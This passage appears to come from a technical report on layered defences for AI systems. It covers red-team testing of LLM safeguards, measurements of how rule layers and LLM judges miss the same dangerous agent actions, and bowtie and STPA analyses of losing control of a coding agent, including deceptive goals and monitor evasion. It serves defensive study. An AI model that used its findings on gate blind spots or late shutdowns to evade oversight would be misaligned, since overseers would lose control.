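The fully defended target has the same rate limit, so some of its zeros are doubtful as well. The zero for excessive agency is sound, because the budget-only target also had the limit and all six findings still appeared there. Results from the filter-only target support the zeros for jailbreaks and system-prompt leakage. For sensitive information, however, the budget controls alone are enough to produce a zero, so the result doesn't show whether the scrubber works. If the scrubber is broken, its owner might not find out until after removing the limit.

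A coverage matrix that allows for masking would look like this:

| Threat | Refusal filter | Budget controls | Authentication and scrubber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Shown on 6 probes | Masked | Not meant for this |
| Sensitive information | No effect | Masked | Designed to stop, not shown |
| Excessive agency | No effect | No effect | Shown on 3 probes, in the full stack |
| System-prompt leakage | Shown on 2 probes | Masked | Not meant for this |
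| Unbounded consumption | No effect | Shown on 3 probes | Not meant for this |

The researcher plans to separate single-request probes from longer sequences in the next version of the test. A simpler precaution is to record which safeguard stopped each probe. The rate limit returns an error code and the refusal filter returns a normal reply containing a refusal, so a tester who recorded both error codes and replies would notice when the rate limit, rather than the refusal filter, had stopped a jailbreak.

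### A wider test of the refusal filter

The researcher also sent 60 prompts to the chat function of each target and counted how many it blocked. Masking also distorted an early measurement in this test, in which both targets with budget controls blocked at least 98% of the prompts because the rate limit was rejecting them. When the researcher spaced the requests out, the budget-only target blocked none of the 60 and the fully defended target blocked 6, all through its refusal filter. Authentication and the scrubber could not affect the count, because authentication protects a different function and the scrubber edits replies without blocking them.

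The filter did much worse here than in the main experiment. It blocked 4 of 20 jailbreaks and 2 of 8 attempts to extract the system prompt, after stopping every probe in both categories before. If it really blocks one jailbreak in five, the chance that it would stop six chosen at random is

$$0.2^6 = 0.000064,$$

or about 1 in 16,000. The six original probes were therefore not a fair sample of the wider set. They probably used wording that the filter already had on its list. "Shown on 6 probes" is still a true entry, but anyone who shortened it to "shown" would be badly misled.

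When a language model reworded the prompts, the filter's block rate fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and by 25 for system-prompt leakage. The budget controls did not weaken, but they had blocked none of the original prompts, so their block rate could not fall. It is still reasonable to expect a limit on speed or length to work the same regardless of wording.

The four main targets are stubs, which return canned replies instead of running a model. For the wider test, the researcher added a fifth target that ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the same defences as the full stack. It blocked exactly the same share of prompts as the full stack, and the researcher concludes that Gemini's safety training added nothing measurable to the filter. But the test counted a prompt as blocked only if the reply contained one standard refusal phrase or an error code, so it would have missed any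 refusal that Gemini worded differently.

### How far the results reach

The stubs behave the same way each time, so the ten runs per target don't show how a real application would vary. The evidence for each cell comes from two to six probes. The scanner is proprietary, so other researchers can check the counts against the released data but cannot repeat the main experiment with the same tool. The lattice also does not measure how often two defences miss the same attack.

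The lattice has no probes for five of the ten current OWASP categories listed in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*: supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, misinformation, improper output handling, and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many applications store documents for a model to search). The six jailbreak probes cover only part of the prompt injection category, because they all put the attack in the user's own message rather than in a document that the model reads.

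The lattice includes excessive agency, but neither of the two defences that the researcher tested individually had any effect on it. This risk has risen to third place on the 2026 list. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says in OWASP's announcement that expert judgement and incident records agree most clearly on this risk. His company sells security for AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

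### Coverage maps built on ATT&CK and ATLAS

Security teams usually fill in their coverage maps without running any attacks. Many use ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques used in real intrusions, published by the non-profit MITRE. A team colours a technique green if it has a detection rule tagged with that technique. On the map described in Elastic's *MITRE coverage*, cells get darker as the number of matching rules grows. The map normally counts only enabled rules, but a user can include disabled ones, so a cell can be shaded even when no enabled rule covers that technique.

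In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined the rules of three commercial endpoint detection products as of October 2022. Each product had rules for between 48% and 55% of the 191 ATT&CK techniques. Without the rules that vendors rated low or medium risk, coverage fell to about a quarter. The number of rules per technique also varied widely. One product had 142 rules for a single technique, while in each product about a tenth of all techniques had just one.

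The technique tags are inconsistent. Virkud and colleagues looked at 37 named threats, such as particular malicious programs, that at least two sets of rules mentioned, and found rules that detected overlapping behaviour but carried different tags. Two products could therefore catch the same attack but show it in different cells of their maps, and a buyer comparing the maps might see a gap that does not exist.

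A detection rule for every technique is not a sensible goal. Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. Some of these leave no trace on the computers that the products monitor, and others look so much like normal activity that a rule would mostly raise false alarms. For these techniques, an auditor should look for another kind of safeguard instead of asking for more rules.

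*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026), from MITRE's own researchers, proposes a finer measure that counts the distinct ways of carrying out a technique and checks how many the rules can detect. If the rules detect two of eight known ways, the cell should contain 2/8 instead of a green square. The paper also proposes rating how hard each signal is for an attacker to avoid and how well it separates attacks from normal activity. The refusal filter would score poorly on difficulty of avoidance because it depends on the attacker's choice of words.

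MITRE's calculator works out these scores from the text of the rules. This is quick and much more informative than a colour. However, the calculator does not launch attacks, so a team whose rules scored 8/8 would know that they were well designed but would still have to test whether they work on its own network.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is the counterpart of ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. It grades techniques as "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized". For example, acquiring a company's publicly available models or data is "Realized", while reading its conference papers for useful details is only "Feasible". The grades can help an auditor decide which rows to examine first, but they describe attacks, not defences. Both catalogues leave out failures that involve no attacker, so neither has a row for an assistant that mistakenly refunds $900 on a $90 order.

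## Do stacked checks on an AI agent's actions fail independently?

The defence lattice did not show how often two defences miss the same attack. Only testing both on the same cases can measure that. Two computer scientists ran such a test in the 1980s on programs that different people had written for the same task. Chenglin Yang of the University of Lancashire has now run one on checks of AI agents' actions, in an October 2026 preprint.

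### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers sometimes protect a critical system by having separate teams write the same program and then comparing the programs' outputs. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railway signals turned red if two programs disagreed. A system with three or more programs can take a majority vote. These methods assume that the teams make different mistakes.

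Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in 1984, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working from one specification, nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already been run on several million cases.

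Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of cases. But more than one program failed on 1,255 cases, whereas independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have done so on only about 126. On two of the 1,255 cases, eight programs failed together.

Some pairs were far worse than the total suggests. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on 936, including all 323. If the two had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been less than one case. The Irvine program was right more than 99.9% of the time, but as a check on the Virginia program it would have caught none of that program's failures.

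Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so the students had not simply copied from their neighbours. One shared fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about 180. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those cases. A shared mistake does not always cause so many joint failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which made programs fail together on only eight cases.

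Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one small application. Two preprints from 2026 repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that both preprints also found substantial shared failure.

### Why hard cases are enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs will fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Shared training or shared textbooks could also explain such results, but neither is necessary.

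Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input $x$. Eckhardt and Lee call this the intensity, and later researchers, as in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, speak of difficulty. Now choose two programmers at random, with no contact between them. On input $x$, both of their programs fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

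$$P(\text{both fail}) = \text{average of } \theta^2 = (\text{average of } \theta)^2 + \text{variance of } \theta.$$

The multiplication rule predicts the squared average. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so multiplying gives too low an answer in any realistic case.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another each does so 60% of the time. Someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin by itself lands tails half the time, so multiplying gives 0.25 for two tails. The true figure is

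$$0.5 \times 0.4^2 + 0.5 \times 0.6^2 = 0.26.$$

Neither coin affects the other. They agree slightly too often because they share the condition.

The error is small for the coins because the two conditions are so similar. For software, Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs in which 99% of inputs cause no failures and a few inputs cause up to a tenth of the programs to fail. The average program fails 2 times in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would fail less than once in a billion times. Because some inputs are harder than others, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs.

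The theorem describes the average over many random choices of programmer, so a particular pair can do better. It also assumes that the same inputs are difficult for both. Ghanem writes the result for two parties that find different things difficult, in which case the extra term is a covariance:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = (\text{average of } b) \times (\text{average of } t) + \text{Cov}(b, t),$$

where $b(x)$ and $t(x)$ are the chances that each of them fails on case $x$. The covariance is positive if the same cases are hard for both and zero if their difficulties are unrelated. If the cases that are hard for one are easy for the other, it is negative, and the pair does better than independent checks would. This gives a mathematical reason for Dung and Mai's preference for techniques with unusual failure modes.

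### Five gates for an agent's actions

An agent with access to tools can delete a company's database or publish a password in one step, so developers often add a gate that checks each proposed action before it runs. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang compares two kinds of gate. One is a rule layer, a list of 174 text patterns that an action must not match. The other is a judge, a language model that reads the action and gives a verdict. The four models used as judges are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

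All five gates examined the same 1,119 actions, which were already labeled with the right answer: 560 to block, 379 to allow and 180 to warn about. The judges did not see each action's written description, because it often revealed the right answer. Yang counts misses only on the 560 actions that a gate should block.

A gate can also return "review", which sends the action to a person. No person took part in the study, so it is unclear whether this should count as a catch. Yang reports every result under both a lenient count, which treats actions sent to review as caught, and a strict count, which treats them as missed.

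Under the lenient count, Haiku and Opus each miss 59 of the 560 actions, or 10.5%. If they failed independently, both would miss the same action about six times, or 1.1%. They actually both miss 29, or 5.2%. Reactor engineers would call this a beta factor of just under 0.5.

The rule layer alone misses 75 actions (13.4%), more than either judge does. But only 7 actions (1.3%) get past both the rule layer and Opus, against a prediction of 1.4%. Replacing Haiku with the less accurate rule layer therefore removes three-quarters of the joint misses.

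### Two ways to measure shared failure

The correlation φ (phi) shows how closely two checks' misses coincide. If the checks miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the cases and both miss a share $P$, then

$$\varphi = \frac{P - p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}.$$

The top of the fraction is the difference between the observed joint miss rate and the one that multiplication predicts. Independent checks have a φ of 0, and checks that miss exactly the same cases have a φ of 1. For Haiku and Opus,

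$$\varphi = \frac{0.0518 - 0.0111}{0.0943} \approx 0.43.$$

For the rule layer and Opus, the same formula gives about −0.015, which is practically zero.

A φ of 0.43 does not tell a developer how much protection a stack provides. Yang therefore also calculates how many independent layers would let through the same share of cases. Suppose that $n$ independent layers each miss a share $g$. All of them miss a case with probability $g^n$. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate $P$ and solving for $n$ gives the number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

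$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}.$$

Real layers rarely have equal miss rates, so $g$ is their geometric mean, which for two layers is $\sqrt{p_1 p_2}$. Haiku and Opus have the same miss rate, so the calculation is short:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.0518}{\ln 0.1054} = \frac{-2.96}{-2.25} \approx 1.32.$$

The two judges together are worth about one and a third layers. For the rule layer and Opus, $g$ is $\sqrt{0.1339 \times 0.1054} = 0.1188$, and

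$$n = \frac{\ln 0.0125}{\ln 0.1188} = \frac{-4.38}{-2.13} \approx 2.06.$$

A result above 2 means the checks miss the same case slightly less often than independent checks would. With only seven joint misses, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.72 to 2.48.

The lowest possible value of $n$ is not always 1. Two checks overlap as much as they can when every case that the better one misses also gets past the other. Their joint miss rate is then the better one's miss rate. For the rule layer and Opus this gives a floor of

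$$\frac{\ln 0.1054}{\ln 0.1188} \approx 1.06.$$

The floor on $n$ rises as the difference between the miss rates grows. Yang also tried a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which misses 85.7% of the dangerous actions. When the list is paired with a judge, the floor is between 1.83 and 1.88, so the pair's score of over 1.9 is almost meaningless. Anyone who reports $n$ should also report its floor.

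### Which pairs add up

The table gives the number of actions that every gate in a stack missed, out of 560, and the number of equivalent layers.

| Stack | Joint misses, lenient | Layers, lenient | Joint misses, strict | Layers, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku + Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 35 | 1.32 |
| Haiku + Sonnet | 43 | 1.28 | 52 | 1.30 |
| Opus + Sonnet | 49 | 1.21 | 53 | 1.22 |
| GPT-5.5 + Haiku | 6 | 1.40 | 31 | 1.34 |
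| GPT-5.5 + Opus | 6 | 1.40 | 27 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.5 + Sonnet | 5 | 1.57 | 32 | 1.44 |
| Rules + GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1.80 | 10 | 1.88 |
| Rules + Haiku | 9 | 1.94 | 14 | 1.86 |
| Rules + Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rules + Sonnet | 10 | 2.13 | 14 | 2.03 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules + all four judges | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.77 |

Every pair that includes the rule layer scores higher than every pair of judges under both counts. In the strict count, four judges together are equivalent to fewer than two independent layers, and they let through 19 actions, more than the rule layer and any single judge let through together.

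Pairing judges from different companies, GPT-5.5 and a Claude model, seems to help a little under the lenient count, but about half of the advantage disappears under the strict count. The GPT-5.5 verdicts also came from an older collection, with no record of the exact version or settings.

Yang therefore tested a fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 431 of the dangerous actions and kept full records. When it was paired with each of the other judges, the pairs were worth between 1.26 and 1.43 layers, about the same as two Claude models. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek were worth only 1.26 layers under the strict count, even though they come from different companies in different countries. DeepSeek and the rule layer were worth 1.83 layers.

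Studies of language models in other settings have also found that their errors overlap. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, and it persisted between models from different companies. Ghanem cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that models' errors are becoming more alike as the models become more capable. If that trend continues, replacing both judges with newer models could lower each one's miss rate but make the second judge less useful.

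### Accuracy is a poor guide to what a check adds

Companies usually report how accurate a check is when tested alone. Yang looked at whether this accuracy predicts how much the check improves a stack. Four different stacks of three can be made from the four judges. For each stack, Yang counted the dangerous actions that it missed and an extra check caught, then added up the four counts, so the total can include the same action more than once.

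Under the strict count, the extra checks performed as follows:

| Extra check | Misses alone | Actions added |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth judge (average of the four) | 13.3% | 22 |
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with a pack of cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| List of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule layer and the average judge are almost equally accurate, but the rule layer adds nearly four times as much. The difference is smaller under the lenient count, where the rule layer adds 31 and the average judge adds 21.

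Adding the cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but the stack still missed exactly the same actions. Nearly all the actions that the new rules caught were in one set of cloud-computing cases, and all four judges were already catching every one of those. By contrast, the crude list of 50 patterns misses six actions in seven, but it caught nine that three judges had missed.

The upgrade also made the rule layer look less independent. On the cloud cases, its score with GPT-5.5 under the lenient count fell from 1.75 to 1.61 layers, even though the number of joint misses stayed the same. The new rules removed only misses that the judge did not share, so shared misses made up a larger proportion of those that remained.

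This was one pack of rules, and another might well close real gaps. An auditor can test this by running the old and new versions on the cases that the rest of the stack misses. A developer with a limited budget could start by writing rules for those cases.

### When a check passes the decision to a person

GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, compared with 3 for the rule layer and between 2 and 17 for the Claude judges. Under the lenient count, which treats "review" as a catch, GPT-5.5 misses only 1.4% of dangerous actions, by far the lowest rate of the five gates. Its miss rate rises to 9.8% under the strict count, which treats "review" as a miss, and that rate is ordinary for a judge.

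The choice of count changed five of Yang's conclusions. Besides GPT-5.5's own miss rate, it affected:

- how strongly GPT-5.5's misses correlate with those of other judges, which looks weak under the lenient count (φ of 0.15 to 0.25) and ordinary under the strict one (at least 0.33);
- whether a rule layer with a judge misses significantly fewer actions than two judges on one of the test sets, which holds in 6 of 12 comparisons under the lenient count and in all 12 under the strict one;
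- how much GPT-5.5 adds to the three Claude judges, which falls from 21 actions to 13 because it had sent the other 8 to review;
- how much a developer gains by using judges from two companies.

In all five cases the lenient count favoured GPT-5.5, the judge that most often declined to decide.

The right count depends on what happens to the actions sent to review. If nobody reviews them, or if they run anyway after a delay, the strict count applies. If a person examines each one, the right figure is between the two counts and depends on how many dangerous actions that person approves. A coverage matrix should therefore list "sends to review" as a dependency on the reviewer. The auditor also needs evidence about the reviewer, such as results from a test with planted mistakes like the one the shop gave its manager.

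### How much is due to difficult cases

The judges may miss the same actions because those actions are hard for any reader, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theorem, or because the models learned from similar data and share particular blind spots. A developer could address shared blind spots by adding a judge with very different training, but this would do little about actions that are hard for everyone.

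Yang tried to separate the effect of difficult actions from that of shared blind spots. For each pair of judges, Yang used the other gates' verdicts to measure how difficult each action was, then calculated how much of the pair's excess joint misses this difficulty could explain. When only the other two judges were used, difficulty could explain 54% of the excess under the lenient count and 62% under the strict one. Including the rule layer lowered these shares to 32% and 48%, because the rule layer's misses are a poor guide to what judges find difficult. The data don't show which measure is right, so the share due to difficulty remains unknown. The unexplained part doesn't prove that the judges share blind spots, since a better measure of difficulty might explain more of it.

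Joint misses were less common among actions disguised with encoded or indirect commands than among undisguised ones. They should have been more common if disguise were another reason the judges missed the same actions.

The same problem affected an earlier study of seven defences for a chat model, *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran an automated attack against each defence separately and compared which harmful requests succeeded. The paper's first version reported that all 15 measurable pairs of defences tended to fail together, with φ between 0.30 and 0.75, similar to the values for Yang's pairs of judges.

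Alotaibi and colleagues have since revised the study and added a control. They ran the attack three times against the model with no defences, and the average φ between runs was 0.62. Excluding the defence that blocked nearly everything, φ for the 15 pairs of defences ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The results for two defences were therefore no more alike than those for two attacks on an undefended model. When they adjusted for how easily each request succeeded without any defence, the average φ fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

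This shows that a high φ by itself is weak evidence that two products share a flaw. The defences are still not independent, though, and a developer who multiplied their miss rates would get the wrong answer. The rule layer in Yang's study provides a partial comparison, because it examined the same 560 actions as the judges. Its φ with each judge was close to zero. Whatever makes those actions hard for one judge also makes them hard for other judges, but apparently not for a list of patterns.

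### Limits of the rule layer's result

Yang's results don't show that the rule layer and the judges fail independently. Yang tested for this with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge misses an action the rule layer missed, divided by the odds that it misses an action the rule layer caught. A ratio of 1 means independence. Yang decided in advance to accept anything between 0.5 and 2 as close enough, but the estimates were too uncertain for any of the four pairs to pass. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.31 to 10.

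All four pairs passed a looser test, which required φ to be below 0.3, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, two judges whose misses are clearly related. Yang had included the pairs of judges to check whether the test could distinguish related misses from independent ones. It could not, so passing it is not evidence of independence. The study found no connection between the rule layer's misses and the judges', but it did not show that there is none.

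The rule layer also had an advantage in most of the data. The 1,119 actions come from three sets, all produced by Yang's project, which also built the rule layer. The developers tuned the rules on one set. When an action in the second set exposed a missing rule, they added the rule and kept the action in the set. The rule layer misses about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of these two sets. In the third set, which covers cloud services and other areas that the rules were not written for, it misses 46 of 87 dangerous actions (52.9%).

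A check that misses half the cases can add little to a stack, however independent it is. On the set where the developers had added missing rules, a rule layer with a judge beat two judges in all 12 strict comparisons. On the cloud set, that pairing won only one of the 12, and Yang withdrew the general claim that such stacks are better. The uncertainty is much greater within each set, and the gap between the two kinds of pair is clear only when all three sets are combined.

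Yang also ran the rule layer and the three Claude judges on 558 risky commands that another research team had collected. Every gate missed most of them. On a scale where 0 is the minimum and 1 is full independence, pairs of the rule layer and a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49 under the strict count, compared with at least 0.86 on Yang's own actions. Pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. Pairs with the rule layer were still more independent, but the multiplication rule would have been badly wrong for both kinds of pair.

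The dangerous actions were fixed examples. Their writers were not trying to defeat the gates and could not revise an action after seeing a gate's decision. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, leaving only the judge to get past. A score near 2 is therefore evidence about mistakes and ordinary misuse, and an auditor should not enter it in a row for cases where the agent, or someone controlling it, is trying to get past the gates.

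### Recording which model answered

An auditor who repeats such a test also needs to know which model gave each verdict. Yang requested Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but an older model, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the substitution was a field recording the model's name. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the cloud set but 32% of those in the set used for tuning, so without the records Yang could have mistaken a difference between two models for a difference between two kinds of action.

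Even the same model version can behave differently. According to the operator's record of the version, Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 harmless actions in one collection and on only 6 in another. The instructions and the way the actions were delivered differed slightly between the two. One objection is enough to stop an action in a stack, so false alarms from each new layer can block more harmless actions.

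The pattern of shared misses changed less than the individual miss rates. When Yang collected the Claude verdicts again with every version fixed, pairs of judges counted as 1.20 to 1.37 layers under the strict count, and pairs with the rule layer counted as 1.88 to 2.18. A developer who changes a judge's model or instructions should therefore expect to remeasure its misses and false alarms, even if the reasons for pairing it with a rule layer still hold.

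## Loss of control drawn as a bowtie diagram and as a control structure

When a company upgrades the model behind an AI agent, all its checks on the agent may be out of date, because it chose them for a less capable system. This is one way a developer could lose control of an AI system. Safety engineers can analyse this hazard with two very different methods. A bowtie diagram shows the barriers before and after one unwanted event. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines who gives commands to whom, and what information they act on.

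### Causes, barriers and consequences

A bowtie diagram has the unwanted event, called the top event, in the middle. Lines connect it to its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and the analyst places barriers along these lines. Barriers on the left prevent the event, and those on the right limit the harm. The left half is a simplified fault tree. The right half is an event tree, which traces the possible outcomes of the event according to whether each response succeeds.

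Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) sketch a bowtie diagram for AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Its top event is that people lose effective control over a powerful AI agent.

| Part of the bowtie | Entries |
|---|---|
| Causes | New capabilities emerge; the AI rapidly improves itself; the AI only pretends to share its developers' goals |
| Preventive barriers | Red-teaming; limits on computing power; tools for examining the model's inner workings |
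| Barriers that limit harm | International shutdown protocols; human oversight; a planned incident response |
| Consequences | The AI pursues its own goals; it acquires new resources; there is a global catastrophe |

The sketch doesn't assign the barriers to particular lines, so an auditor would have to do that first. Limits on computing power could slow an AI's efforts to improve itself, and tools for examining the model might reveal deception, but neither would do both. So although the sketch has three preventive barriers, some causes may face only one or two of them.

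Some of the entries are also incomplete as barriers. *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (Johnson, Manton and colleagues, 2018) requires an active barrier to detect a problem, decide what to do and act, and LOPA requires the same of a protection layer. Red-teaming only detects problems, so the complete barrier would be to test the model and withhold it if the test finds deception. An auditor would then ask who has the authority to withhold it.

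Without such rules, people tend to put everything they can think of on the diagram. Johnson and colleagues reproduce a drilling contractor's bowtie with 20 preventive barriers and 32 that limit harm. They warn that such a diagram can convince managers that an accident is impossible. Under their rules, a line from a cause usually has one to five barriers.

### Escalation factors

An escalation factor is a condition that defeats or weakens a barrier. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Escalation factors* gives the example of a car whose tyre bursts on a motorway. The driver can keep control by steering into the skid, and not knowing to do so is an escalation factor. It goes on the diagram beneath the barrier it weakens, rather than among the causes, because it can't burst the tyre. The analyst can then add a measure against it, such as advanced driver training.

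Two barriers with the same escalation factor share a weakness. In the AI example, human oversight and incident response both depend on records of what the agent did. An analyst would write "the logs omit some of the agent's work" beneath each, and the repeated entry would show that both could fail together. An entry such as "oversight does not notice the problem" would be much less useful. The Civil Aviation Authority advises against entries that only restate a barrier's failure, because they don't explain why it fails.

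Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis*, found a shared weakness of this kind in a bowtie for a dam. Their top event is losing control of the spillway gates, which release excess water. The barriers include intrusion detection, plausibility checks on sensor readings and alarms for the operators. All three rely on the control network, although they look independent on the diagram, so an attacker who got into the network might be able to defeat them all. A similar loss of control occurred at a Norwegian dam in April 2025, when hackers opened the floodgates through an online control panel with a weak password, and four hours passed before the operators regained control.

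A bowtie shows a weakness shared by several barriers only if the analyst adds it to the diagram, and the usual advice discourages this. The Civil Aviation Authority warns that too many escalation factors make a diagram unmanageable. Johnson and colleagues would leave most training, maintenance and contractor management off the diagram because these affect so many barriers. This keeps the bowtie readable but removes many of the influences that barriers share.

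### STPA in four steps

STPA is based on the work of Nancy Leveson at MIT, who treats safety as a problem of keeping a process under control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a coding agent used inside an AI company. The paper describes a generic company, based on public documents from developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and assumes that it already has monitoring, human code review and restricted environments for its agents. Under the paper's definition, the company has lost control when people can no longer reliably limit, inspect, reverse or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

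The first step is to list losses and hazards. Carlucci and colleagues list six losses, including the loss of trade secrets and of human control over the company's code. They also identify eight hazards, which STPA defines as system states that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. One of these, H-4, is that the safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy.

Each hazard is then turned into constraints on the system. For H-4 there are three:

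- **SC-4a:** The safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy.
- **SC-4b:** If they do not, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can handle.
- **SC-4c:** If the mismatch has already caused losses, the company must halt the model, audit what it did, repair the harm and validate the safeguards before restarting it.

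The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows commands going down and feedback coming up. The three controllers here are an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent. The oversight team can shut down a running copy of the agent or replace its output. The engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or shut it down. The agent writes code and runs commands. Each controller acts on its own picture of what it controls, and that picture may be wrong or out of date.

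In the third step, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe. The four possibilities are shown here for the oversight team's shutdown command.

| How a command can be unsafe | The shutdown command |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent keeps running while it produces harmful output |
| Someone gives it when it is not needed | The team shuts down an agent that is working normally |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent has already produced harmful output |
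| It stops too soon or lasts too long | No entry |

Carlucci and colleagues find 22 unsafe control actions in total.

The fourth step is to work out what could cause each one. A controller might make a bad decision despite having good information, or act on information that is wrong or late. Alternatively, a correct command might never arrive, or might arrive and not have the expected effect. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios and a second copy of it to sort them into types, 35 of which appear in their final table. Four of these types could explain a late shutdown:

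- the company's approval process takes too long;
- the warning reaches the oversight team late;
- the warning is buried in routine data;
- automated systems have already picked up the harmful output.

### A shutdown that comes too late

Suppose that an agent's changes normally take 120 minutes to pass review and enter the company's shared code. If the agent writes something harmful, a warning reaches the oversight team after 30 minutes, which is about the delay that OpenAI reports for its own monitoring. A manager takes 25 minutes to approve a shutdown, and the shutdown takes 1 minute:

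$$30 + 25 + 1 = 56 \text{ minutes}$$

The company therefore has more than an hour to spare. It then upgrades the agent to a model that works faster and explains its changes more convincingly, so the changes enter the shared code after 40 minutes. The shutdown now comes 16 minutes too late, and other systems may already be using the harmful code.

The monitoring, the manager and the shutdown command all worked as well as they did before the upgrade, but the company is in the state that H-4 describes because it designed its safeguards for a slower agent. SC-4a required the company to compare these times before introducing the new model, and SC-4b requires it to notice the problem now and fix it. Cutting the approval time to 12 minutes would still leave the shutdown 3 minutes late. The company could instead let the oversight team shut down the agent without approval, which would take 31 minutes.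 It could also hold every change until the monitoring is complete, but it would lose some of the speed it wanted from the upgrade.

A bowtie would show the monitoring and shutdown as a complete barrier that detects, decides and acts. A careful analyst might ask whether the barrier acts in time, or add "the new model works faster" as an escalation factor. STPA makes this timing question harder to miss because the analyst has to consider whether each command could come too late.

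### Missing owners and gradual drift

Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. One of them, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is a way to find gaps in the plan for a system. They applied it to AI companies' published accounts of their safeguards and to the relevant laws, and found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. Four duties had no named owner, including pausing or restricting a model if confidence in it falls. The documents also described technical controls, such as lists of permitted commands, without specifying who keeps the underlying rules up to date. In the late-shutdown example, it might be nobody's job to notice that the safeguards no longer match the model.

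The study also finds that a named official can expand a model's deployment, but no named official can reduce it. This seems overstated, because the study's own table includes an executive safety officer who can authorise or restrict the scope of deployment. The gap may be limited to withdrawing a model already in use. Companies may also have assigned these duties without publishing the details, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge.

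The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks at how ordinary variation in people's work can combine to cause harm. It produced four patterns:

- **Drift.** Staff gradually relax several safeguards under the same pressure to work faster.
- **Model upgrades.** A new model behaves differently overnight, while the monitoring is still set up for the old one.
- **Agent-written standards.** The agent's code and tests accumulate until they become the standard for judging its later work.
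- **Anchored review.** A reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with the code and checks whether the two agree, instead of judging the code independently.

Drift is a potential common cause of failure. The company's policies determine the agent's permissions, the review requirements and the thresholds for alerts, so a general push for speed could weaken all three. Growing use of agents could also weaken review. At Anthropic, people review roughly thirty summaries of agent activity a week, and if that number stays the same while usage grows, they will see a smaller share of the activity.

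These patterns are hypotheses. FRAM is meant for analysts who can observe people at work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only published descriptions to work from. The method also assumes that everyone involved is trying to do a good job, which would not be true of an agent deliberately evading its monitors.

### Using the two methods together

A bowtie makes it easy to see when a known cause has no barrier. If a company removed "international shutdown protocols" from the AI example because none existed, a manager could see at a glance how few barriers were left on the right-hand side. This would be hard to find in STPA's long tables of commands and scenarios.

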